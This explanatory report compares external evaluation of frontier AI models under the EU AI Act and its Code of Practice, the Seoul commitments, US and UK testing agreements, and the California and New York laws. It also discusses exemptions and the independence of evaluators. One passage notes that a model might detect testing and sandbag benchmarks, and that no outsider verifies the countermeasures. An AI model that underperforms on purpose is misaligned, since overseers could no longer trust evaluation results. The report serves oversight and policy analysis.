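# External evaluation of frontier AI models: the EU Code of Practice compared with the Seoul commitments, government testing agreements, and California and New York law

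## The regimes and the companies they cover

External evaluation of a frontier AI model is testing by people outside the company that built it. They may examine what the model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2024, governments and companies have included such testing in several texts: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul, agreements between developers and government testing bodies in the US and the UK, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. Some of these are laws and others are promises, and they cover overlapping but different sets of companies.

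### Why outsiders test at all

Developers know their own models best and test them before release, but they also decide how much risk is acceptable, and they earn nothing from a model until it ships. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that almost all AI companies had left their thresholds for acceptable risk undefined. It also cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, and even those tests seemed to lack validity. This evidence dates from July 2025, before any of the binding rules discussed here applied. California's legislature similarly found that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public, according to the text of the law reproduced in the policy database AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*,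 2025).

A government that wants a trustworthy result also needs its own questions, because a model can do well on a widely circulated test by having in effect already seen the questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, made this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale had just released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the US government's testing centre, and had tested about 30 frontier models on it. The best models answered roughly 67% correctly. More worryingly, models that recognised a question as having both harmless and dangerous uses still answered it in most cases. A developer could have found this in-house, but then the public would have learned of it only if the developer chose to publish.

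An unreleased AI model sits on its developer's servers, so outside testers see only as much of it as the developer or the law allows. Much of the difference between the regimes is in how much access testers get and whether the developer or the law decides it. By contrast, car safety testers can buy the product they test. US government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set national standards, as the Associated Press recalls in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

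Outside testing of AI models is evidently feasible, despite their complexity. By May 2026, President Trump's Commerce Department had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Trump nonetheless told reporters that September that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The number of evaluations does not show how much outside testing can find.

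### Evaluation, audit and inspection

An external evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks whether a company follows the law or its own rules, for instance whether it ran the tests it promised in its safety policy. People often call any outside check an "audit", but the two can reach different results. A developer with a lax policy can pass an audit with a dangerous model, and a model can do well in outside testing even though its developer skipped half of its own procedures.

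The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the accord behind Trump's remark, is mainly about audits and internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Under the list of deadlines, an internal team is to monitor model safety and a board committee is to review compliance. A company could meet all these deadlines without giving outside testers access to a model.

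Unlike both of these, an inspection is carried out by a regulator under legal powers, and the company cannot decline. The clearest example is in the EU. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of the most advanced models received additional questions about their safety duties. The AI Office can also demand access to a model, so an inspection may include an evaluation.

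### The European Union

The EU regime consists of a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code that explains how to comply with it. The Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, puts some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. In mid-2025 CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models with systemic risk.

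Article 55 of the Act gives providers of such models four duties:

- to perform model evaluations that identify and mitigate systemic risks;
- to assess and mitigate those risks more generally;
- to track and report serious incidents;
- to keep the model secure, both physically and against cyberattack.

None of the four requires evaluation by anyone outside the company. That requirement comes from the second layer, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, with backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It published the result on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. Two of them, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers. The third, Safety and Security (hereafter "the Code"), is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, and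 it sets the terms on which those companies bring in independent external evaluators. The Act itself provides for outside evaluators only in Article 92, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by adhering to the Code. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", which is slightly too strong. Article 55 reserves that presumption for companies that follow harmonised European standards, and lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until those standards exist. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the benefit of signing as less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance by other means.

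Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

On 1 August 2025 the European Commission confirmed the code as an official compliance tool and named the first signatories. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put their number at 26. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21, with xAI in a separate note. The drop matters less than the totals suggest because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all remain. Many of the other signatories are smaller companies that may never train a model with systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter is optional for them, and the public list does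 not show which of them adopted it.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For external evaluation this changes nothing: xAI has accepted the same terms as OpenAI or Google. Meta's position is quite different. It declined to sign at all, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported alongside the US government's complaint that the Commission was forcing American companies to join. Meta remains subject to the four duties of Article 55, but it has made no commitment to the Code's terms on outside evaluators. CSET expects the Code to signal how much rigour regulators want from non-signers as well, which is plausible, though a signal is weaker than an undertaking.

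The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). News reports sometimes mention many more signatories. The more than 180 organisations reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), for example, signed a different code, which concerns the Act's transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content.

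### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text is the oldest of the group and legally the weakest. The British and South Korean governments announced it with sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated. Of the seven original companies from outside the US, only Cohere and Mistral AI are on the Commission's list of Code of Practice signatories.

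The Seoul companies promised to publish a safety framework (a document setting out which risks they would treat as intolerable and what they would do about them) before the next summit, in France. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they are to consider results from external evaluations "as appropriate", whether from independent evaluators, their home governments or other bodies those governments approve. They affirm external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as current best practice. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. This last promise covers both evaluation and audit without distinguishing them, and a company can keep it by explaining that no outsiders are involved.

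The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. They set no computing threshold. Unlike a fixed number, this definition keeps up with the technology, but each company judges for itself whether its models qualify, and the commitments name no authority that could correct that judgment.

### Testing agreements with the US and UK institutes

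In the US, a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) signs agreements with individual developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "US centre" is the simplest name for all three. The latest change fits the vocabulary of Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order also led NASA to revise its wording, according to the updated page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). The centre's new name had appeared in the press by 12 October, and NIST uses it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

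The centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the government evaluate the companies' models and do research with them. They bind only the developers that chose to sign, and the centre has not announced agreements with Meta or Amazon.

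The centre's legal and financial position is weak. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law, which means it had no statute of its own until then. Its budget is $10 million a year, and by November it had been without a permanent director for months, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the Associated Press that centre staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

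The UK's AI Security Institute has roughly eight times that budget. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It also depends on developers' consent. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. Both memoranda cover AI security among other subjects and are not legally binding.

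The Seoul text defines a company's home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Although Britain co-hosted the summit, none of the first sixteen companies to make the commitments has its headquarters there. (Google DeepMind is in London, but its American parent made the commitments.) So when the UK institute tests an American model, it acts as an independent evaluator or as a body that the US government deems appropriate.

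### California and New York

California and New York have passed laws. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", meaning one whose training uses more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can pass the threshold by further training an older model.

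A second threshold defines "large frontier developers" as frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total, so a lab with few customers still qualifies if its parent company has enough revenue. Both of the law's provisions on third-party evaluators apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a very large model before it has much revenue has to publish basic facts about the model but doesn't have to publish anything about outside testing.

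New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is now very similar to California's law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments added California's computing and revenue thresholds and much of its language, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a Californian company with users there falls under both laws.

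New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee it. Large developers must file a statement with the office that identifies them and their main owners, and renew it every two years. These filings should give the state something like a register of the companies it regulates. California's SB 53 doesn't require an equivalent filing.

Both laws deal with catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the EU's systemic risk. Both laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape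 from its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes slow, diffuse harm and would rarely cover manipulation of public opinion, which signatories of the Code must always assess.

The EU also sets a lower compute threshold, a tenth of the American one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally be subject to the duties of Article 55 in the EU but to none under either state law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. Neither state requires an audit, because legislators removed that requirement from earlier drafts. The state rules may not last, because the Trump administration would prefer a single federal standard, but Congress has so far failed to agree on one.

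### Where the lists overlap

Only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI appear in all three places: among the first Seoul companies, on the Commission's page and in the US centre's agreements. Meta made the Seoul commitments and joined the White House accord, but it has not signed the Code and is not among the centre's announced partners. Statutes matter most for a company in that position, because SB 53 and the AI Act apply to any developer above their thresholds, regardless of what it has signed.

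| Regime | Author | Legal nature | Companies covered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | EU legislature | Binding law | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| The Code | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the AI Act | Signatories with such models, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI; not Meta | Published 10 July 2025; confirmed 1 August 2025 |
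| Seoul commitments | UK and South Korean governments, with the companies | Voluntary pledge | 16 companies at first, more by February 2025 | 21 May 2024 |
| US centre's agreements | The centre and each developer | Voluntary agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | August 2024 (first two, since renegotiated); May 2026 (other three) |
| UK arrangements | UK government and each developer | Non-binding memoranda | Consenting developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI | February and July 2025 for those two |
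| SB 53 | California legislature | Binding state law | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; third-party provisions only above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York legislature | Binding state law | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 |

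## When an outside evaluation is required and when it can be skipped

Only the Code makes outside evaluation the default for a new model and specifies when a company may skip it. The Seoul commitments leave that choice to each company, and the US and UK agreements depend on the developer's consent. California and New York require large developers to disclose what role outsiders played in assessing a model, but they don't require any outside involvement.

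### How the Code's rule works

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, put the rule in Appendix 3.5. It applies during the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before it places a model on the EU market, and it amounts to a procedure:

1. The signatory lists the systemic risks that its model could pose. The list always includes the four that the Code specifies, such as cyber offence, and may include others.
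2. For each risk, it checks whether the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If so, it may skip outside evaluation for that risk.
3. If not, it looks for qualified independent evaluators, meaning people with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.
4. If it finds them, they test the model for that risk, in addition to the company's own testing.
5. If an early search produces nobody suitable, the company may rely on its own tests, but it must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

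A signatory applies the procedure separately to each risk, so it may need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. It makes each of these decisions itself. The AI Office sees the reasoning in the Model Report, a confidential risk report that the signatory writes for each model, but the report is normally due only when the model goes on the market. A company that wrongly claims an exemption can therefore release the model before the AI Office can question the claim.

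### The similarly-safe test

Most signatories will choose one of their own models as the reference, because they must know its architecture, capabilities and safeguards in detail. The Code assumes a company has that knowledge of any model it built. For another developer's model, the company needs all the information a full risk assessment would require, including the model's parameters, so OpenAI could hardly use one of Anthropic's closed models.

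The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about than with the reference model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

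In this hypothetical example, a developer has a flagship model on the market and wants to release a smaller successor. The developer runs two benchmarks for each of two risks.

| Risk | Benchmark | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Laboratory protocols | 62% | 61% |
| Biological weapons | Troubleshooting virus experiments | 38% | 38% |
| Cyber offence | Finding software flaws | 45% | 34% |
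| Cyber offence | Writing working exploits | 18% | 27% |

The new model meets the benchmark condition for biological weapons but fails it for cyber offence because it scored 27% on exploits. Its average cyber score fell from 31.5% to 30.5%, but the average doesn't matter because every relevant score has to be equal or lower. The developer must therefore look for outside evaluators for cyber offence and can skip them for biological weapons if the other two conditions hold.

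The Code leaves some room for argument because it lets a signatory disregard minor gains in capability that cause no material increase in risk. A score of 19% on exploits would probably qualify, but it would be much harder to justify disregarding the gain if a model wrote 50% more working exploits than its predecessor.

Measurement error also complicates the comparison. If the exploit benchmark has 200 tasks and both models solve 18% of them, chance could hide a true difference of seven or eight percentage points in either direction (at 95% confidence, treating the two runs as independent). With 2,000 tasks, the figure falls to a little over two points. The Code calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to account for such uncertainty. A tie on a small benchmark is weak evidence, so a developer with only a small benchmark should want the new model to score clearly below the reference.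 A tie is also weak evidence when both models score near the maximum, because the benchmark is then too easy to show a difference between them.

Equal benchmark scores are not enough on their own. If the new model could operate a computer unsupervised for hours and the reference model could not, the developer would have to consider whether this created a new way to carry out a cyberattack.

The test's main weakness is that a shallow check by the developer determines whether outsiders carry out a deeper one. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and score low on purpose, a behaviour known as sandbagging. The Code's general rules for model evaluation, which apply to the benchmark runs, include techniques to minimise sandbagging, but nobody outside the company has to confirm that the techniques worked.

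#### Why older models can serve as references

A reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Samwald and colleagues make an exception for models placed on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, probably because no model had been through the Code's assessment by then. Without the exception, there would have been nothing to compare a new model with, and even a slightly cheaper version of an existing product would have needed outside evaluators.

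The drawback is that an older reference model may never have had an outside evaluation itself. Its time on the market is accepted instead, though the company can't use a model as a reference if it has reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The exception also matters less each year, because AI models have improved so much since mid-2025 that a new flagship will rarely score at or below one from that time on every relevant test. The exception now mainly benefits small, cheap models.

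As signatories complete assessments, more models become references for later comparisons. Appendix 2 does not clearly settle whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can become one. Suppose model B skips outside evaluation because it is about as safe as model A, and model C then skips it by comparison with B. Each step might involve a small gain that the developer disregards as minor, and after several steps the gains could add up to something substantial. Arguably B cannot be a reference, because it did not go through every part of the full assessment, but just as arguably it did complete the assessment, since the exemption is part of the rules. The first reading is safer, and the AI Office could remove the doubt by adopting it in guidance.

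If a reference model loses its status, for example because an incident shows that its risks were unacceptable, the developer has six months to either find another reference model that satisfies the test or complete everything it skipped for the newer model, including the outside evaluation. Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

### When the search for an evaluator fails

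A signatory may also skip the outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators, promptly notified those it identified, and still could not appoint any. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days.

To count as qualified, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them. A company can therefore still use the exemption when experts are willing to do the evaluation but refuse to accept confidentiality.

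A company that goes without an outside evaluation has less latitude in deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. The Code requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and to apply them with a safety margin. For example, a developer might treat a score of 50% on a cyber benchmark as the danger line and keep a margin of 10 points, so that it releases models scoring up to 40%. Without an outside evaluation, it is less sure that its own testers found everything the model can do, so it widens the margin to 15 points. A model that scores 38% would have passed under the original margin, but now the developer has to add safeguards and reassess the risk, or hold the model back.

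These figures are invented, and the Code gives none. The Code sets no minimum for the extra margin, so a company could in principle note the added uncertainty, conclude that the risk is still acceptable and release the model on schedule. It does have to justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report. No public body runs the missing tests, although small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for support. The burden of using the exemption will therefore depend on how closely the AI Office reads those justifications.

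### How the duty changed during drafting

The drafters took about eight months to arrive at this rule. The first draft, from November 2024, was broad and vague. Signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out that this went further than the AI Act. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", so a company could use its own staff. The article also questioned whether the AI Office had the expertise to test the most complex models.

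The requirement was narrower in the December 2024 draft. Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory needed outside assessors for a risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of comparable models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The drafters explained that developers had called the market for evaluators immature and feared that compulsory assessment would become a system of official pre-approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing, and the drafters set these conditions as a compromise.

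That version had a serious flaw because the baseline could be any model with systemic risk on the EU market, including a competitor's, even if that model had not passed any assessment under the Code. Once one company had released a dangerous model, its rivals could have argued that theirs added nothing new, though they would still have needed evidence.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, made outside assessment the default for every systemic risk that the developer identified. It exempted models that were similarly safe to a suitable reference model and "safely derived" models, such as a compressed or lightly retrained version of a model that had already passed. The drafters warned that defining similar models too broadly "would potentially open a big loop-hole". The duty would not have applied until 2 November 2025, and developers could have turned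 down evaluators who would not protect their secrets.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, noted that that draft made it harder for developers to exclude themselves from outside assessment. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, some technology industry bodies listed "burdensome" external risk assessments among the remaining serious problems.

Soder and Oueslati (2025) made the fullest argument for a strict rule in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. They argued that testers of AI models have a great deal of freedom in choosing their methods, so a company that tests only in-house both designs the test and judges the result. EU law already requires third-party assessment for products as ordinary as syringes and boilers. They also thought a strict rule would help small firms that build products on large models, because these firms, unlike carmakers, can't demand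 certificates from their suppliers. The comparison with boilers is limited, because boiler inspectors have settled standards to apply and evaluators of AI models mostly do not. If anything, though, the lack of settled methods strengthens the argument against relying on in-house testing, since it gives a company's own team more ways to reach a convenient result.

Soder and Oueslati wanted only one exemption, for companies that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The final text gives 20 business days as an example search period, which is also four weeks, up from two in the third draft. But it also keeps the exemption for similarly safe models.

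| Version | When outside evaluation was due | Grounds for skipping it | Models that could serve as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Before deployment, to a "sufficient" extent | None specified | None specified |
| Second draft, December 2024 | If the developer could not rule out added risk or lacked expertise | No qualified assessor after a good-faith effort | Models with systemic risk already on the EU market |
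| Third draft, March 2025 | By default for all identified risks, from 2 November 2025 | Safely derived or similarly safe model; no qualified assessor despite best efforts | Models that had passed the Code's process or were on the market before 2 May 2025 |
| Final text, July 2025 | By default for each identified risk | Similarly safe or safer model; no qualified evaluator despite an early search | Models that have passed the Code's process or were on the market before 10 July 2025 |

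The final July text is stricter than the March draft in some ways and looser in others. It drops the grace period and the separate exemption for derived models, which now have to pass the similarly-safe test. But the March draft denied the similarly-safe exemption to a model with any additional capability, while the final text allows gains that don't materially raise the risk. The March draft also applied the test to the model as a whole, so the successor in the invented example would have needed outside evaluation for biological weapons too, because of its exploit score.

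A less obvious change is that the final text narrows the outsiders' role. The March draft had "assessors" carry out risk assessments, including model evaluations, while the final text has "evaluators" conduct only the model evaluations. They measure what the model does, and the company judges whether the resulting risk is acceptable. This could largely reassure developers who had feared pre-approval by outsiders.

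### "As appropriate" and other ways of leaving it open

The Seoul companies promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", much the same phrase as in the AI Act's recital. The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so each company does. One advantage over a detailed rule is that a company cannot avoid an outside evaluation by pointing to a benchmark score or a failed search for evaluators. But an outsider cannot show that a company broke the promise. Under the Code, a critic with access to the Model Report can ask which reference model the company used, what the scores were and how long the public call for evaluators stayed open.

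Under the US and UK testing agreements, a developer that has not signed one does not have to give the institutes access to its next model, however dangerous that model may be. The agreements have still led to a good deal of testing. A company may have good reasons to cooperate voluntarily, such as access to government expertise on weapons that it could not easily hire. A voluntary system is weakest when a company has something to hide or falls out with the government, which is when outside testing would be most useful.

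Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act ever requires an outside evaluation. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to disclose how far such evaluators were involved with a new model. A developer that used none can comply by reporting that. Disclosure may still create pressure to use outside evaluators, because customers and journalists can compare companies' answers.

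### The audits that California and New York dropped

Both states considered requiring a different outside check, an annual independent audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required one for large developers, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025. New York's bill also began with an annual audit requirement. The final act does not contain it, though law firms give different accounts of when it was dropped.

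Both laws still require developers to publish a safety framework, but the public cannot see whether a company follows it from day to day. The case for annual audits is that an auditor with access to internal records could check this. Supporters of outside checks in Europe could cite the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent. Soder and Oueslati observed that it requires yearly external scrutiny of very large online platforms, even though few organisations had experience of such work when the duty began.

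Technology companies have opposed audit mandates as burdensome. A company with a lax framework can also pass an audit easily, and people may then trust the certificate more than they should. This seems a better reason to make frameworks stricter than to forgo audits. Losing the audit mandate affected external evaluation indirectly, because an audit would have led to outside model testing only where a company's own framework promised it.

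### The promises of late 2026

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 includes a promise of something close to the audits that state legislators had removed. This is a new form of outside scrutiny for a company like Meta, which did not sign the Code. But unlike Appendix 3.5 of the Code, the accord does not require companies to bring in outside evaluators for any type of model or level of risk.

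The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, mentions outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. According to The Next Web's report that month, six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, while Google and Meta did not. The signers chose almost the same qualifier as the Seoul text had used two and a half years earlier, even though the Code had since replaced it with conditions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had all accepted for the EU.

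### Models held back from the EU market

The Code requires a signatory to complete the full risk assessment, with outside evaluators, before it places a model on the EU market. During development, the company must keep assessing the model, but it can use lighter tests that need not follow the appendix that calls for outside evaluators. If the results are worrying, the company should test more widely or more deeply, or start the full assessment early. Because it can choose among these options, outside evaluators may not see the model even then.

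Appendix 3.5 may thus never apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use or sells only outside Europe. If a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, one response the Code lists is to keep it off the market. That is a sensible safety measure, but it means that European rules may never require outside testing of the models that most worry their developers. In March 2025, the Code's drafters proposed that signatories should at least consider telling the AI Office about a powerful model in significant internal use, while confirming that no notification was necessary for models that would stay off the EU market.

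A limited release is harder to classify. Under the AI Act, supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity can count as placing it on the market, even if the model is free. A restricted release that includes European business customers could therefore trigger the duty, while one confined to American partners would not.

#### The case of Claude Mythos

This mattered in 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models caused concern and the company released them only to a limited number of approved organisations. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not among the early ones. The French site BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the EU gained access after five months of negotiations, which means they began around April.

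In June, Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to selected partners when a US export order led it to halt access to both that model and Fable 5. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) collects reactions to the halt. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the technology companies Dragos and Cisco, kept their access to the preview version, while ENISA was cut off. By 27 June, Anthropic had clearance to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026).

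Brussels announced on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, according to Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026). The agency was already testing the model by then, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts this three months after the first partners received the model. BDM reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

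All of this concerns Mythos 5. It is unclear whether any EU body ever had access to the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Constantin's report that the June order cut ENISA off suggests that the agency had some access, or at least an arrangement to get it. The September reports suggest otherwise, since they say the EU had finally won access after months of talks.

ENISA got its access through negotiation, and none of these reports describes its tests as an evaluation under Appendix 3.5. If Anthropic had been preparing to place Mythos 5 on the EU market, the Code would have required it to look for independent evaluators for cyber offence, and the export order would not obviously have excused it. Appendix 3.5 does not require evaluators to be European, so the company could have appointed American ones.

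## Who counts as an independent evaluator

When the Code requires a developer to use an outside evaluator, the developer chooses the evaluator and may also pay for the work. The Code therefore has to distinguish evaluators who merely deal with a company from those who depend on it, which it does in one sentence of its glossary. That sentence clearly excludes some evaluators but leaves the status of others, including government institutes, uncertain.

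### The Code's definition

An "independent external" evaluator is a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be "otherwise free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions" or making recommendations, including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies. Samwald and colleagues use "including" to introduce a term's minimum requirements, so these safeguards and policies are compulsory. A professor with no ties to OpenAI would still need a contract protecting her conclusions to count as independent.

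The definition covers only the evaluator's ties to the company under test, not ties to a rival developer or to a government. The glossary doesn't define "associates", so it is unclear whether the term includes a company's large shareholders.

The Code's separate conditions on expertise, information security and confidentiality apply as well.

### Fees from the developer

The Code requires evaluators to be independent of the developer, but it allows the developer to pay them. Signatories must give their evaluators adequate resources, including a computing budget. A firm paid a bonus for a favourable result would not be independent, because the bonus would give the developer influence over its conclusions.

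It is harder to say how large a fee can be before it creates dependence, because the Code sets no percentage of income as a threshold. Suppose two firms each charge a developer €700,000 for a test. The fee is 5% of the first firm's annual revenue of €14 million and 70% of the second firm's €1 million. Only the second firm looks financially dependent.

A low limit on the share of income an evaluator can get from one developer would exclude most specialist firms, because there are so few developers to work for. A firm whose only income was fees from five developers would get at least 20% of it from at least one of them, so a 15% limit would disqualify the firm from testing that developer's models. Firms with other income, such as large consultancies, could meet the limit more easily, but they may know less about testing frontier models.

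### Free model credits

Developers sometimes give researchers credits to run a model for free. These credits don't make a non-profit dependent on the developer if it uses them only for the evaluation, because they are then part of the computing budget that the Code requires the developer to provide.

The answer could change if the non-profit also relies on free credits for its other research. If it has a budget of €3 million and uses credits worth another €1 million, it would have to raise a third more money to do the same work without them, which might amount to financial dependence. It may also be operationally dependent, because a donor could replace the money but couldn't provide access to a closed model. The Code doesn't mention credits, so a signatory would have to argue each case from the general definition.

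An evaluator that takes nothing from a developer may still hope to be given access again. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists this hope among the conflicts of interest that evaluators' own rules fail to address. It is probably the hardest of these to remove while developers choose their evaluators.

### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have tried to fill some of these gaps themselves. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. They also say frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluation organisation, have other significant business with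 it or make any payment contingent on its findings.

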